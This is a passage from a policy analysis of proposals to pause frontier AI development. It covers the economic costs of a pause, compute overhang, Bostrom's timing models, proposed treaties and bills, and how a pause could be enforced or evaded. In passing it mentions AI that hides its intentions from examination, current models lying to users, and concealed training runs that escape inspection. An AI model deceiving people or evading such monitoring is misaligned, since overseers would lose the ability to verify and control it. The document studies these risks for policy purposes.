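The economic costs of the halts described so far differ greatly. The Swiss government says its ban on GM crops has had no noticeable effect on the economy, while economists put the cost of Germany's nuclear closures at billions of euros a year. A pause in AI development would delay the benefits of better models, drive away money and skilled people, help developers who do not pause, and require someone to enforce it. These drawbacks grow at different rates, and some depend on both the length of the pause and whether people know when it will end. If developers catch up quickly afterward, they recover some of the delayed benefits, but people lose some of the extra time the pause was meant to provide.

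### How the costs grow

The harm from delayed benefits grows roughly in proportion to the delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day and argues that a superintelligence could cure disease and aging. At that rate, about 31 million people die in six months. This is an upper limit on the deaths a six-month pause could cause, because it assumes that superintelligence would prevent nearly every death and would arrive a full six months later. The actual setback may be shorter than the pause. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay set dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days. Knowing when a pause will end does little to reduce the harm, since a patient who needs a cure now cannot wait for it.

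Money and skills are more sensitive to what people expect. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues that new technologies depend on hype because investors pay for what a company promises to do later. Venture capital can leave a field and return quickly, but skilled people move more slowly. If people expect a ban to last more than a few years, students choose other subjects and some researchers change careers, and they take longer to win back than investors do.

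A known end date lets a company plan. Suppose it costs a company $2 million a month to keep a team of researchers while they cannot train models, and $30 million to dismiss the team and hire another later. If the company knows the pause will last a year, it keeps the team, for $24 million. If it knows the pause will last three years, it dismisses the team on the first day and loses $30 million. If it doesn't know, it might keep the team for fifteen months in the hope that the pause is nearly over, and then dismiss it. That would cost $60 million, twice what the company would have lost if it had known the pause would last three years.

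A stated end date helps only if the company believes it. Most of the dated halts in the previous section's table overran, so investors would have good reason to treat a one-year AI pause as a pause of unknown length.

How much a pause helps competitors depends on how far ahead the pausing developers are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, others would probably catch up in a couple of years. Any pause shrinks the lead, and one that lasts longer than the lead lets competitors overtake the developers who paused.

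A pause with a fixed end date does not necessarily limit this cost better than one without. Bostrom points out that a leading developer who pauses alone can resume when a competitor catches up. Nobody knows in advance when that will happen, but resuming at that point limits the damage better than promising to stop for two years.

Enforcing a pause becomes harder over time, mainly because training becomes cheaper. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett writes that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. He argues that even if an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive, hardware progress could bring the price back down within about a decade. Better algorithms reduce the cost further, and small groups of researchers can develop them and share them as text. He compares the problem to tax havens, which survive because each one profits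 from refusing to cooperate with other countries, and thinks the profit from AI would be much larger. He therefore suggests that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades might require a global police state, though he is unsure.

A critic in the discussion below the essay replied that people and governments would almost certainly give up the pause first. This seems right, so the likelier result of rising enforcement costs is that the pause collapses. An uncertain end date makes this worse, because a developer who expects to wait indefinitely has a much stronger reason to move abroad or work in secret than one who expects to be free to train models in six months.

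### Compensation and the Lake Tahoe moratorium

Companies that lose money in a halt may ask the government for compensation. German courts awarded no compensation for years of reactor operation that parliament had granted and soon withdrew. In the United States, whether a company is entitled to compensation depends partly on whether the halt is temporary or permanent.

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that a regulation generally counts as a taking if it leaves an owner with no economically beneficial use of his land. The owner in that case, David Lucas, had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, and two years later the state barred him from building on them. The state eventually paid him about $1.6 million and then sold the lots to a developer for $785,000 (Dumas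 2003, *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*).

The Court had to decide in 2002 whether the same rule applied to a moratorium. Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, was losing its clarity because roofs and roads around it increased runoff. In 1981 the two states' planning agency halted most building on the most sensitive land until it could adopt a regional plan. The plan was late, so the agency declared a second moratorium of ninety days and then extended it to eight months. Together the two lasted 32 months. Landowners sued, and the trial judge ruled for them, partly because the moratoriums had no stated end date and so were not truly temporary (Firestone 2003, *Temporary Moratoria and Regulatory Takings Jurisprudence After Tahoe-Sierra*).

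The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the owners. It held that judges must consider the whole life of a property, not just the 32 months, and reasoned that land "will recover value as soon as the prohibition is lifted." It also feared that officials who had to pay for every delay would rush their decisions.

Under the ruling, some temporary halts could still require compensation. The justices said that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", and that a series of "rolling moratoria" might amount to a permanent taking. Individual owners could still win by showing how much they had lost and what they had reasonably expected when they bought. The dissenters counted the halt as almost six years long, because a court order and a later plan had kept the land idle until 1987. For the owners, this is the better count, since it made no difference to them which document stopped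 them from building.

The law thus gives American governments a financial reason to present a halt as temporary, much as the Swiss constitution does. A government that adopts a ban as permanent and repeals it six years later may owe owners compensation for those years, but owners have a harder time claiming it if the government called the ban a moratorium from the start.

The Court's reasoning fits land better than AI. An empty lot is still there after 32 months, but by then chips have lost much of their value and researchers have found other jobs. Even so, AI companies would probably struggle to get compensation for a short pause, because they could keep selling access to existing models and so would not have lost all use of their property. The Court also held in 1979 that a ban on selling eagle feathers did not count as taking them from their owners.

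### The search for past examples of overhang

If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI developers might suddenly recover the lost progress. AI Impacts looked for earlier examples of this in 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries, most of which record how a technology's cost and output changed. These sources provided several hundred graphs.

The author looked for a steady trend, then a pause, then unusually fast growth back to the trend. To count as overhang, the pause also had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and the catch-up had to come from better inputs, meaning things the technology relies on, as AI relies on chips. The author also considered products that governments had banned and later fully legalized.

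*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* found no good example of overhang, in which a technology quickly returns to its old trend after a pause. The closest was the land speed record, which nobody broke between 1939 and 1947 and which rose little more until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once these were used in cars, speeds rose very fast for two years. They did not quite reach the old trend, and then progress stalled again. Optical cables fit the pattern almost perfectly, but only because the next generation of cables needed three technical improvements at once. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that producers had stored up cheaper methods. A commenter in a forum discussion of the study said that something similar to overhang might have happened to the US Navy between the world wars,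 but not to the navies of other great powers.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons for the lack of examples. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with strict rules. Investors and skilled people leave. A technology's inputs may also improve more slowly when a major customer stops buying them. Race cars use a negligible share of the world's jet engines, but AI developers buy a large share of advanced chips.

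This is useful evidence that catching up is not automatic, but it is limited because most of the several hundred graphs do not contain a pause that had an outside cause and later ended completely, so they cannot show what happens after one. The burst of nuclear tests in 1961 and 1962 resembles overhang, but it was a backlog of tests rather than a jump in what the weapons could do.

AI may also differ from the technologies in the sample. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts page points out that most technologies are held back by a lack of research on the technology itself, so there is nothing to catch up with when a pause ends. AI may be held back mainly by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. One could answer, following the study, that a pause would also slow progress in chips, because chipmakers need AI customers. But most proposals would leave existing models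 in use, so companies would still buy chips to run them and could use those chips to train new models once the pause ended.

### A threefold fall every year

According to the treaty proposal, algorithms have historically improved threefold a year, so developers need only a third as much computation each year to train a model of a given capability. If this continued during a pause in training, they would need 243 times less computation after five years (3^5) and 59,049 times less after ten (3^10).

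After the pause, a company could train a model with the same amount of computation as its last one and get a result that would have needed 243 times as much before the pause. The new model wouldn't be 243 times as capable, because developers usually have to multiply the computation to get each further improvement. But the company would skip the models it would otherwise have released in the meantime, so people couldn't get used to them or study their faults. Cheaper chips would add to the jump. If the price of computation halved every two and a half years, the same budget would buy four times as much after five years, raising the combined factor to 972.

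A fixed limit on computation would let models improve throughout the pause. The treaty proposal would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. After a little over four years, a run at that limit could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations at the start of the pause, which is the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. To hold capability constant, governments would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10^21 operations after five years and 1.7 × 10^19 after ten. At 400 trillion operations a second, a single chip would need about 79 years to carry out 10^24 operations. It could complete a run at the five-year limit in four months and one at the ten-year limit in twelve hours. Inspectors can find a building with thousands of chips, but they could hardly check every machine that has one.

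The institute's researchers therefore want to restrict research on algorithms as well, although they call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea. They also warn that algorithms improve unevenly. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Another such invention could make a limit obsolete with little warning.

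The results depend heavily on the yearly rate, as the table shows. Barnett cites an estimate that the computation needed for computer vision halved every nine months, or fell about 2.5-fold a year.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Total fall after 5 years | Total fall after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 243-fold | 59,049-fold |
| 2.5-fold | About 100-fold | About 10,000-fold |
| 2-fold | 32-fold | 1,024-fold |
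| 1.5-fold | About 8-fold | About 58-fold |

Progress could well slow during a pause. The threefold rate comes from years when companies kept spending more on research and could test ideas in ever larger runs. Without those runs, they might not learn which ideas work at full scale. Restrictions on research would slow them further, as would the loss of staff and investors. Governments could also lift a limit in stages, which would spread out the jump.

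On the other hand, AI is already speeding up AI research, as METR found at Anthropic. If companies could keep using their existing models for research during a pause, algorithms might improve by more than threefold a year. So some jump after a long pause seems likely unless the pause also covers research, but the 59,000-fold figure is a ten-year extrapolation, not a forecast.

### How long a delay is worth accepting

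How much weight these costs deserve depends partly on whose interests count. Bostrom has given two very different answers. One is in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which considers delay from the viewpoint of a utilitarian who wants the greatest total well-being, including that of people who do not exist yet. It concludes that a delay of more than 10 million years could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk to humanity's survival by one percentage point.

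Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years and every year is worth the same. A delay of 10 million years would then remove 1% of the total value, while extinction would remove all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore exactly offset that delay. If the future were longer, the same reduction in risk would justify a longer delay.

Barnett finds the argument's premises weak. They are that people alive today are replaceable, that the distant future matters as much as the present, that twice the resources would produce twice the value, and that a civilization that waited a million years would still want to create something we would value. Barnett notes that people who worry about AI having slightly wrong values should also worry about how human values might change in that time.

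In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average, and that they would have about 1,400 after a successful launch of superintelligence. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

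Waiting can make sense in this model if safety research reduces the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterward (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of it each year, so that r is about 0.105. The formula then recommends launching after about nine years, when the risk is still 19%. At that point another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die while they waited, and four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so the gain and the loss are equal.

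In Bostrom's more complicated versions, people who care less about the distant future should wait longer, and so should those unwilling to risk their remaining years for a chance of many more. The old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. In many versions, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully, because researchers would learn most when they could test the actual system. He stresses that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy, and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

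The 97% figure shows a weakness in the approach. Bostrom notes that the risk can also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. By the same calculation, it would be acceptable to kill almost 97% of people for certain if the rest could then live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would agree to this, which suggests that people care about more than average life expectancy. They may also want their children to grow up and humanity to continue. A reply in *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a forum discussion of the paper, accepts that people have such preferences and defends the approach as one part of a more complex ethical view.

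Someone who cares mainly about people alive today need not favor haste, either. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the paper's accelerationism "abhorrent" under present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that the race to superintelligence could kill him before he reaches 65.

Under the two ethical views, a pause must reduce risk by very different amounts to be justified. On Bostrom's 2026 assumptions, a one-year delay benefits people now alive if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by roughly two percentage points. On his 2003 argument, a ten-millionth of a percentage point would be enough to justify the same delay. Many people with either view could therefore support a short pause if researchers made rapid progress on safety during it. People with different views would disagree about a pause of several decades, especially if most of the useful safety research came in the first few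 years.

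## Proposals for an AI pause and the dispute over how it should end

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support international work on the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They wanted governments to be able to slow AI down but did not ask for a pause. Other proposals are more definite, ranging from a wait of two or three months after each new model to a permanent ban on superintelligence.

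### A waiting period and a ten-year pause

The shortest proposed halt is a waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei suggests barring a company for 60 to 90 days from using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Under the rule, the company could still sell the new model and do research with its older ones.

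Each wait would end automatically, without anyone having to show that the model was safe. The rule itself would have no end date, though, and the agency could perhaps extend a three-month wait to a year without a new law.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that if the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, it would delay AI that could fully automate AI research by about two months. It would delay AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide ranges. They are four or five times the group's estimates for Anthropic's own 14-day wait, so the delay seems to grow roughly in proportion to the length of the wait.

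The assumption about small improvements is generous, as Lifland says. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from American, British and Canadian institutions proposed a much longer "hardwired pause" of about ten years on training new frontier models. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained to Nautilus how it would work. Training a model requires certain chip operations that inference, or running a finished model, does not. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. People could keep using existing AI, but neither a company nor an AI model could practically train a successor on the new chips.

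Governments would also have to find and register most existing training chips, and check that nobody used them for training until inference-only chips had replaced them. Fithian, Holliday and an economist at Berkeley add in an article for Mint that an international body could run "scientific preserves", where researchers would use training chips for declared work.

They write that the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Ten years is therefore an estimate of how long the pause could hold, not yet a date on which it would expire.

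If governments did set such a date, developers would have few chips ready for training when it came, because factories would have spent years making the other kind. This would reduce the hardware overhang, although better algorithms could still cause a jump. The pause would also outlast its end date, since factories need time to change what they produce. The Berkeley paper warns that the owners of existing frontier models could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulate them. Those companies would then have a reason to seek an extension, much as Swiss farmers defend the GM crop moratorium.

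### Pauses that wait for rules or for safety research

The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issued safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit a plan to the department before developing an advanced model, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Sanders and Casar want prison terms of up to 20 years for people who violate the pause. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves them.

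Officials would have to write rules to end this pause, but nobody would have to show that advanced AI was safe. The 2014 pause on virus research funding had a similar condition and lasted 38 months, even though the departments that had to meet it already existed. AI companies could lobby for the new department to move faster, but they could not meet the condition themselves.

Sanders's earlier bill on data centers, which he announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would keep its moratorium in force until Congress passes AI legislation that "expressly terminates" it, according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. A comprehensive safety law that did not mention the moratorium would therefore leave it in place.

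The treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has much stricter conditions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22. Some models behind the frontier in 2025 exceeded the upper limit, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

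MIRI's researchers do not specify the exact conditions for lifting the restrictions. They suggest that alignment researchers should first have a several-year record of solving the problems they take on, and that experts should agree the methods will work on superintelligence. Governments might also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build the technology. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

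All this could take decades. The researchers accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but argue that governments should prepare for a long one because nobody knows how hard alignment is. If it turned out to be easy, governments could end the pause early.

Stopping early might be harder than this implies. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement, so both would presumably have to consent. Experts would also have to agree, which could give a determined minority something close to a veto, as a similar requirement does for heritable genome editing.

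### The permanent ban on superintelligence

The other part of the Sanders and Casar bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and the new department would supervise the destruction of any that existed. This ban has no end date and no condition for ending it, so only a later Congress could lift it.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. He told the Associated Press that a ban would be "a positive change for the foreseeable future", the Los Angeles Times reported. His comment sounds more like support for a long moratorium than for a permanent ban. MIRI's researchers also want superintelligence to be possible eventually. The bill may therefore attract the kind of mixed alliance that Herzog and Parson described.

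The bill also bans AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. MIRI's researchers write that current models tend to lie to their users. A strict regulator could therefore apply the ban to models that Casar says people would keep.

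The table shows who could end each of these halts and what would happen if nobody did anything.

| Proposal | Who could end it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Nobody needs to; an agency could lengthen it | Each wait lapses after 60 to 90 days |
| Hardwired pause | The governments that agreed to it | Unclear, but factories go on making inference-only chips |
| Data center moratorium | Congress, by a law that says so | Continues |
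| Pause in the Sanders and Casar bill | The new department, by issuing rules, or Congress | Continues |
| MIRI's treaty | The Executive Council | Continues |
| Ban on superintelligence | Congress, by repeal | Continues |

### Computing caps

A slowdown would avoid some of these difficulties, because nobody would have to decide when to restart. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of a company's computing power that it uses to make its models more capable. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power this way and 19% to serve customers. The paper suggests a cap of 15%.

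The company would log who ran each job on its chips, for how long and on what kind of chip. AI classifiers and human staff would then sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. Any job that did would count toward the cap, even if it also improved safety. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

Larsen and Dean, of the AI Futures Project, roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast progress driven by AI research on AI. That is several times the effect of a 60 to 90 day wait. The cap would also cost companies less than its size suggests, since they could sell the computing power they no longer used for research. But the plan depends on sorting research from other computing jobs, and Larsen and Dean admit that many are borderline.

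In July, the AI Futures Project published several options for the United States. The simplest was a pause that would last until the government could put a more flexible rule in place. Companies would have to use all their active computing power to serve customers. Researchers could still prepare training data and find ways to run models more cheaply, so progress might speed up when the pause ended.

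For the longer term, companies could devote at least 70% of their computing power to serving customers and 25% to published safety research. Alternatively, the government could bar them from doing AI research with any model less than about nine months old.

The most ambitious option was a limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work would cause an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below, for example, 1% a month. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 30% (1 − 0.99^36). The AI Futures Project calls a 1% monthly limit "enormously high" and points out that American aviation rules allow no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. It proposed the limit because it thought an unrestricted race would be even more dangerous.

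### Whether a temporary pause would be extended

Barnett expects extensions mainly because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he points out that the danger people worry about most is an AI that hides its intentions even from close examination. He therefore doubts that companies could prove a system safe even within decades. Only a breakthrough in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might change this.

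He gives two further reasons. A longer pause creates a larger overhang, so people who expect the jump may keep delaying the restart or allow it only very slowly. The pause could also attract supporters with other motives, such as people who fear for their jobs.

Past moratoriums support Barnett's conclusion better than his main reason for it. Most halts with an end date overran, but several halts, including the gene-splicing pause, ended although nobody had shown that the activity was safe. The difficulty of proving safety is therefore a problem only for a pause that cannot end without proof, or something close to it. Amodei's waiting period has no such condition, and the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill requires only rules before it can end.

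MIRI's treaty comes much closer. It would require a record of success and expert agreement rather than proof, but researchers would have to build that record on models weaker than the ones they are worried about. Experts disagree about whether methods that work on weak models will work on superintelligence, and embryo editing has the same problem.

Some of Barnett's critics propose selective restrictions instead of a complete halt or a complete restart. Regulators would permit only particular systems that experts had found safe. The FDA took a similar approach with 23andMe, allowing carrier tests first and tests for cancer risk later. MIRI's treaty would also exempt AI with a specific use, such as self-driving cars. But a general-purpose model is one product with thousands of uses, so regulators cannot approve it one use at a time as easily as they can a set of genetic tests.

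A risk limit also avoids the problem of proof, since assessors would have to estimate a danger but not rule it out. Governments and companies would need to trust the assessors, and Lifland writes that contested judgments seem unavoidable given the current science. The AI Futures Project called a risk limit its ideal in July but now recommends computing caps for the time being.

Demand makes a long extension of a moratorium less likely for AI than it was for GM crops or cloning. Investors and AI companies would push hard for a restart. But most proposals would leave existing models in use, so ordinary customers would keep what they already had. The people with the most to gain from a restart might be future patients who do not know that a better model would have helped them. The pressure to end an AI pause could therefore be weaker than the popularity of AI suggests, though it would probably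 still be much stronger than the pressure to plant GM maize in Switzerland.

### What the time is for

Agreeing or disagreeing with a "pause" means little until its supporters say what they would do with the time. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from the same debate as Barnett's, argues that people do not pause most new technologies, so advocates have to show that the benefits would clearly outweigh the drawbacks.

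*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a mathematical model to illustrate why the purpose of a pause matters. In the model, existing AI creates some danger every month, and each step to a more capable AI creates more. If developers learn nothing during a pause and the supply of computing power does not grow, the pause only adds months of exposure to existing AI.

If computing power keeps growing, an early pause can reduce the total risk even if nobody learns anything during it. In the main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard while developers wait, because the first model is not very dangerous, and it reduces the later hazard by 0.201. The net reduction of about 0.17 would raise a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 71%. A pause that begins after month 12.8 increases the risk, because the model developers hold by then is much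 more dangerous to keep.

A pause apparently reduces risk because developers have more computing power afterward, so they spend less time at each dangerous stage. This makes overhang an advantage, contrary to what most people expect. The result assumes that going twice as fast makes each month only twice as dangerous. If speed adds more danger than that, because people have no time to notice problems, the result could reverse. The finding that an early pause is better than a late one seems more believable than the estimated size of the benefit.

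Most of the proposals include a purpose for the extra time. In his first essay on pacing, published in September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two would "greatly reduce the risk" if developers used it to advance alignment. He also wanted more time for interpretability, testing and better-run operations, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up a more lasting regime.

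A pause's purpose can also determine when it ends. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies should resume, as slowly as they could without falling behind. The pause would end when the talks either produced an agreement or failed, and American officials would have to judge when they had failed. The nuclear test negotiators of 1958 had a similar plan, and their halt, intended to last one year, lasted 34 months while they talked.

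### Whether a long pause needs a police state

Barnett's second argument concerns enforcement. He used an estimate of how much computing the human brain does to suggest that developers could eventually train human-level AI with about 10^24 operations. A brain performing 10^15 operations a second would do that many in about 32 years. That much computation cost around $1 million in 2023, and because a brain runs on only 12 watts, he saw no reason the cost could not fall much further. The estimate happens to equal the upper limit in MIRI's treaty, so if it is right, the treaty would eventually permit a training run large enough for human-level AI.

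To stop progress in algorithms, governments would have to police what researchers write to one another. Barnett quotes a scenario by Bostrom in which everyone must wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officers watch for suspicious behavior. Barnett also worries that the damage would outlast the pause, noting that decades of communist rule still influence how people vote in eastern Germany. He accepts that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but does not think the evidence for one is strong enough. *AI pause will likely backfire* goes further, treating permanent global tyranny as an existential risk in itself.

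History gives some reason to doubt that long restraint requires such methods. The halts on new reactors, human cloning and edited babies lasted for decades under ordinary governments. In most fields, innovation happens in a few places that have skilled people, investors and a market. When regulation stops it there, it often does not move elsewhere. Preventing an invention is also easier than preventing people from copying one that exists. If AI companies could not train new models, many of their researchers would leave for other fields, and algorithms would probably improve more slowly.

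This evidence covers about fifty years at most, and mainly technologies with weak demand. It is also weaker for secret state programs. The Soviet Union, for example, signed a treaty banning biological weapons but kept developing them.

Chip production offers a more specific answer to Barnett. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and depends on mirrors from a single German firm. *AI breakout time*, a proposal for an enforceable pause, points out that sales of $400 million machines are much easier to trace than sales of $40,000 items. Fithian adds that training GPT-6 Astra used more than 100,000 chips for about four to six months. Companies also report their chip purchases to the tax authorities, since they would otherwise lose large deductions.

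This is a good answer for the first few years of a pause, but it becomes weaker as algorithms improve, as the Berkeley authors acknowledge. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, a developer could reproduce Astra with about 400 chips after five years and about two after ten. If it fell 1.5-fold a year, the developer would still need about 1,700 chips after ten years. A hardwired pause could therefore last its full decade only if algorithms improved much more slowly than they have recently, or if inspectors found nearly every training chip.

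That is why MIRI's researchers also want to restrict research. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, so inspectors could rely on interviews and whistleblowers instead of watching the whole population. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could also examine the methods and data in permitted training runs for signs of forbidden research. None of these methods works in a secret data center. AI models could also do some of the research, and running them takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor nearly every cluster.

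MIRI's researchers concede that a government could abuse a system that tracks chips and researchers, but argue that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research, and that the alternative may be worse. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world.

Barnett seems right about a pause that lasts several decades while algorithms keep improving. For a pause of about five years, governments could probably rely on inspecting large data centers and monitoring chip factories, which would be intrusive for a few companies but hardly noticeable to anyone else.

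The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* doubts that any treaty would work. It says that the nuclear nonproliferation treaty began with five recognized nuclear powers and that four more countries have since built the bomb. It credits American promises to defend allies with keeping the number low. Four in more than fifty years is a better record than the article suggests, but the point about allies is useful because it implies that countries would need something in return for giving up advanced AI. MIRI's researchers suggest offering them security and access to AI infrastructure.

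### The American and Chinese governments

A long pause would need the United States and China to agree, and neither government wants one. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He regards AI as a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins". In early October he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

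Instead, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of board members to oversee the process, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord does not commit anyone to pause, but it says that turning the steps into law later may make sense.

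The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so the Sanders and Casar bill may get more attention in 2027. It would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. Some in the industry object to any mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The AI Futures Project replies that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill or steal.

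China's reaction to Amodei's September essay was hostile. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called it an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American "monopolistic hegemony", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips, so Beijing could easily see his plan as a way to preserve the American lead. MIRI's treaty and the hardwired pause partly avoid this problem because they would apply the same limits to both countries.

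There are small signs of cooperation. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part of his plan, but that it could change within months if AI-enabled cyberattacks became bad enough. The nuclear powers similarly changed their minds, signing the 1963 treaty less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

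### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Few developers work at the frontier, which should make a pause easier to arrange. Two American companies lead the field, and Fithian says that OpenAI alone has more hardware than all of China. Earlier moratoriums also involved small groups, since few people could splice genes in 1974 and only three countries had tested nuclear weapons by 1958. But an AI pause has to include the followers as well as the leaders, because a company six months behind would threaten the lead of one that paused. The halt to nuclear tests survived without France, which joined neither the 1958 moratorium nor the 1963 treaty, because French tests did not threaten the superpowers' lead.

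Much more money is at stake in AI than in most of the earlier cases. The Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts AI with Asilomar, arguing that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. Weak demand helped preserve the halts on cloning and GM crops, but AI developers don't face weak demand, so a voluntary pause is more likely to end early than those halts were. If the pause were required by law, some companies would keep lobbying for its repeal and others would keep looking for ways around it.

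People disagree about how easily violations of a pause could be detected. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a system that would let governments and companies slow or pause AI together. Anthropic warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever secretly continued could inherit the lead. Fithian thinks cheating at the scale needed to advance the frontier would be very difficult, and notes that the site where OpenAI trained Astra is larger than Central Park.

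Both can be right, because it is easy to see a data center without seeing what work is done inside it. In this respect, a training run is more like an underground nuclear test than an atmospheric one. The 1963 test ban treaty did not cover underground tests, but an AI treaty would have to cover training inside data centers, because nearly all training happens there.

AI is changing faster than governments usually write rules. The virus research that the US government paused in 2014 was much the same when it restarted 38 months later. In September 2026, Amodei warned that powerful misaligned AI agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to twelve months. If a government took 38 months to design a pause, its limits on computation might no longer match what models could do.

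A late pause would also have to restrict more activities. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes limits on training, on post-training and on inference. If a dangerous model already exists, limits on training do little about it, and governments have to control who runs it and for what purpose. This would be more intrusive than inspecting training runs, because people can copy a finished model and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train.
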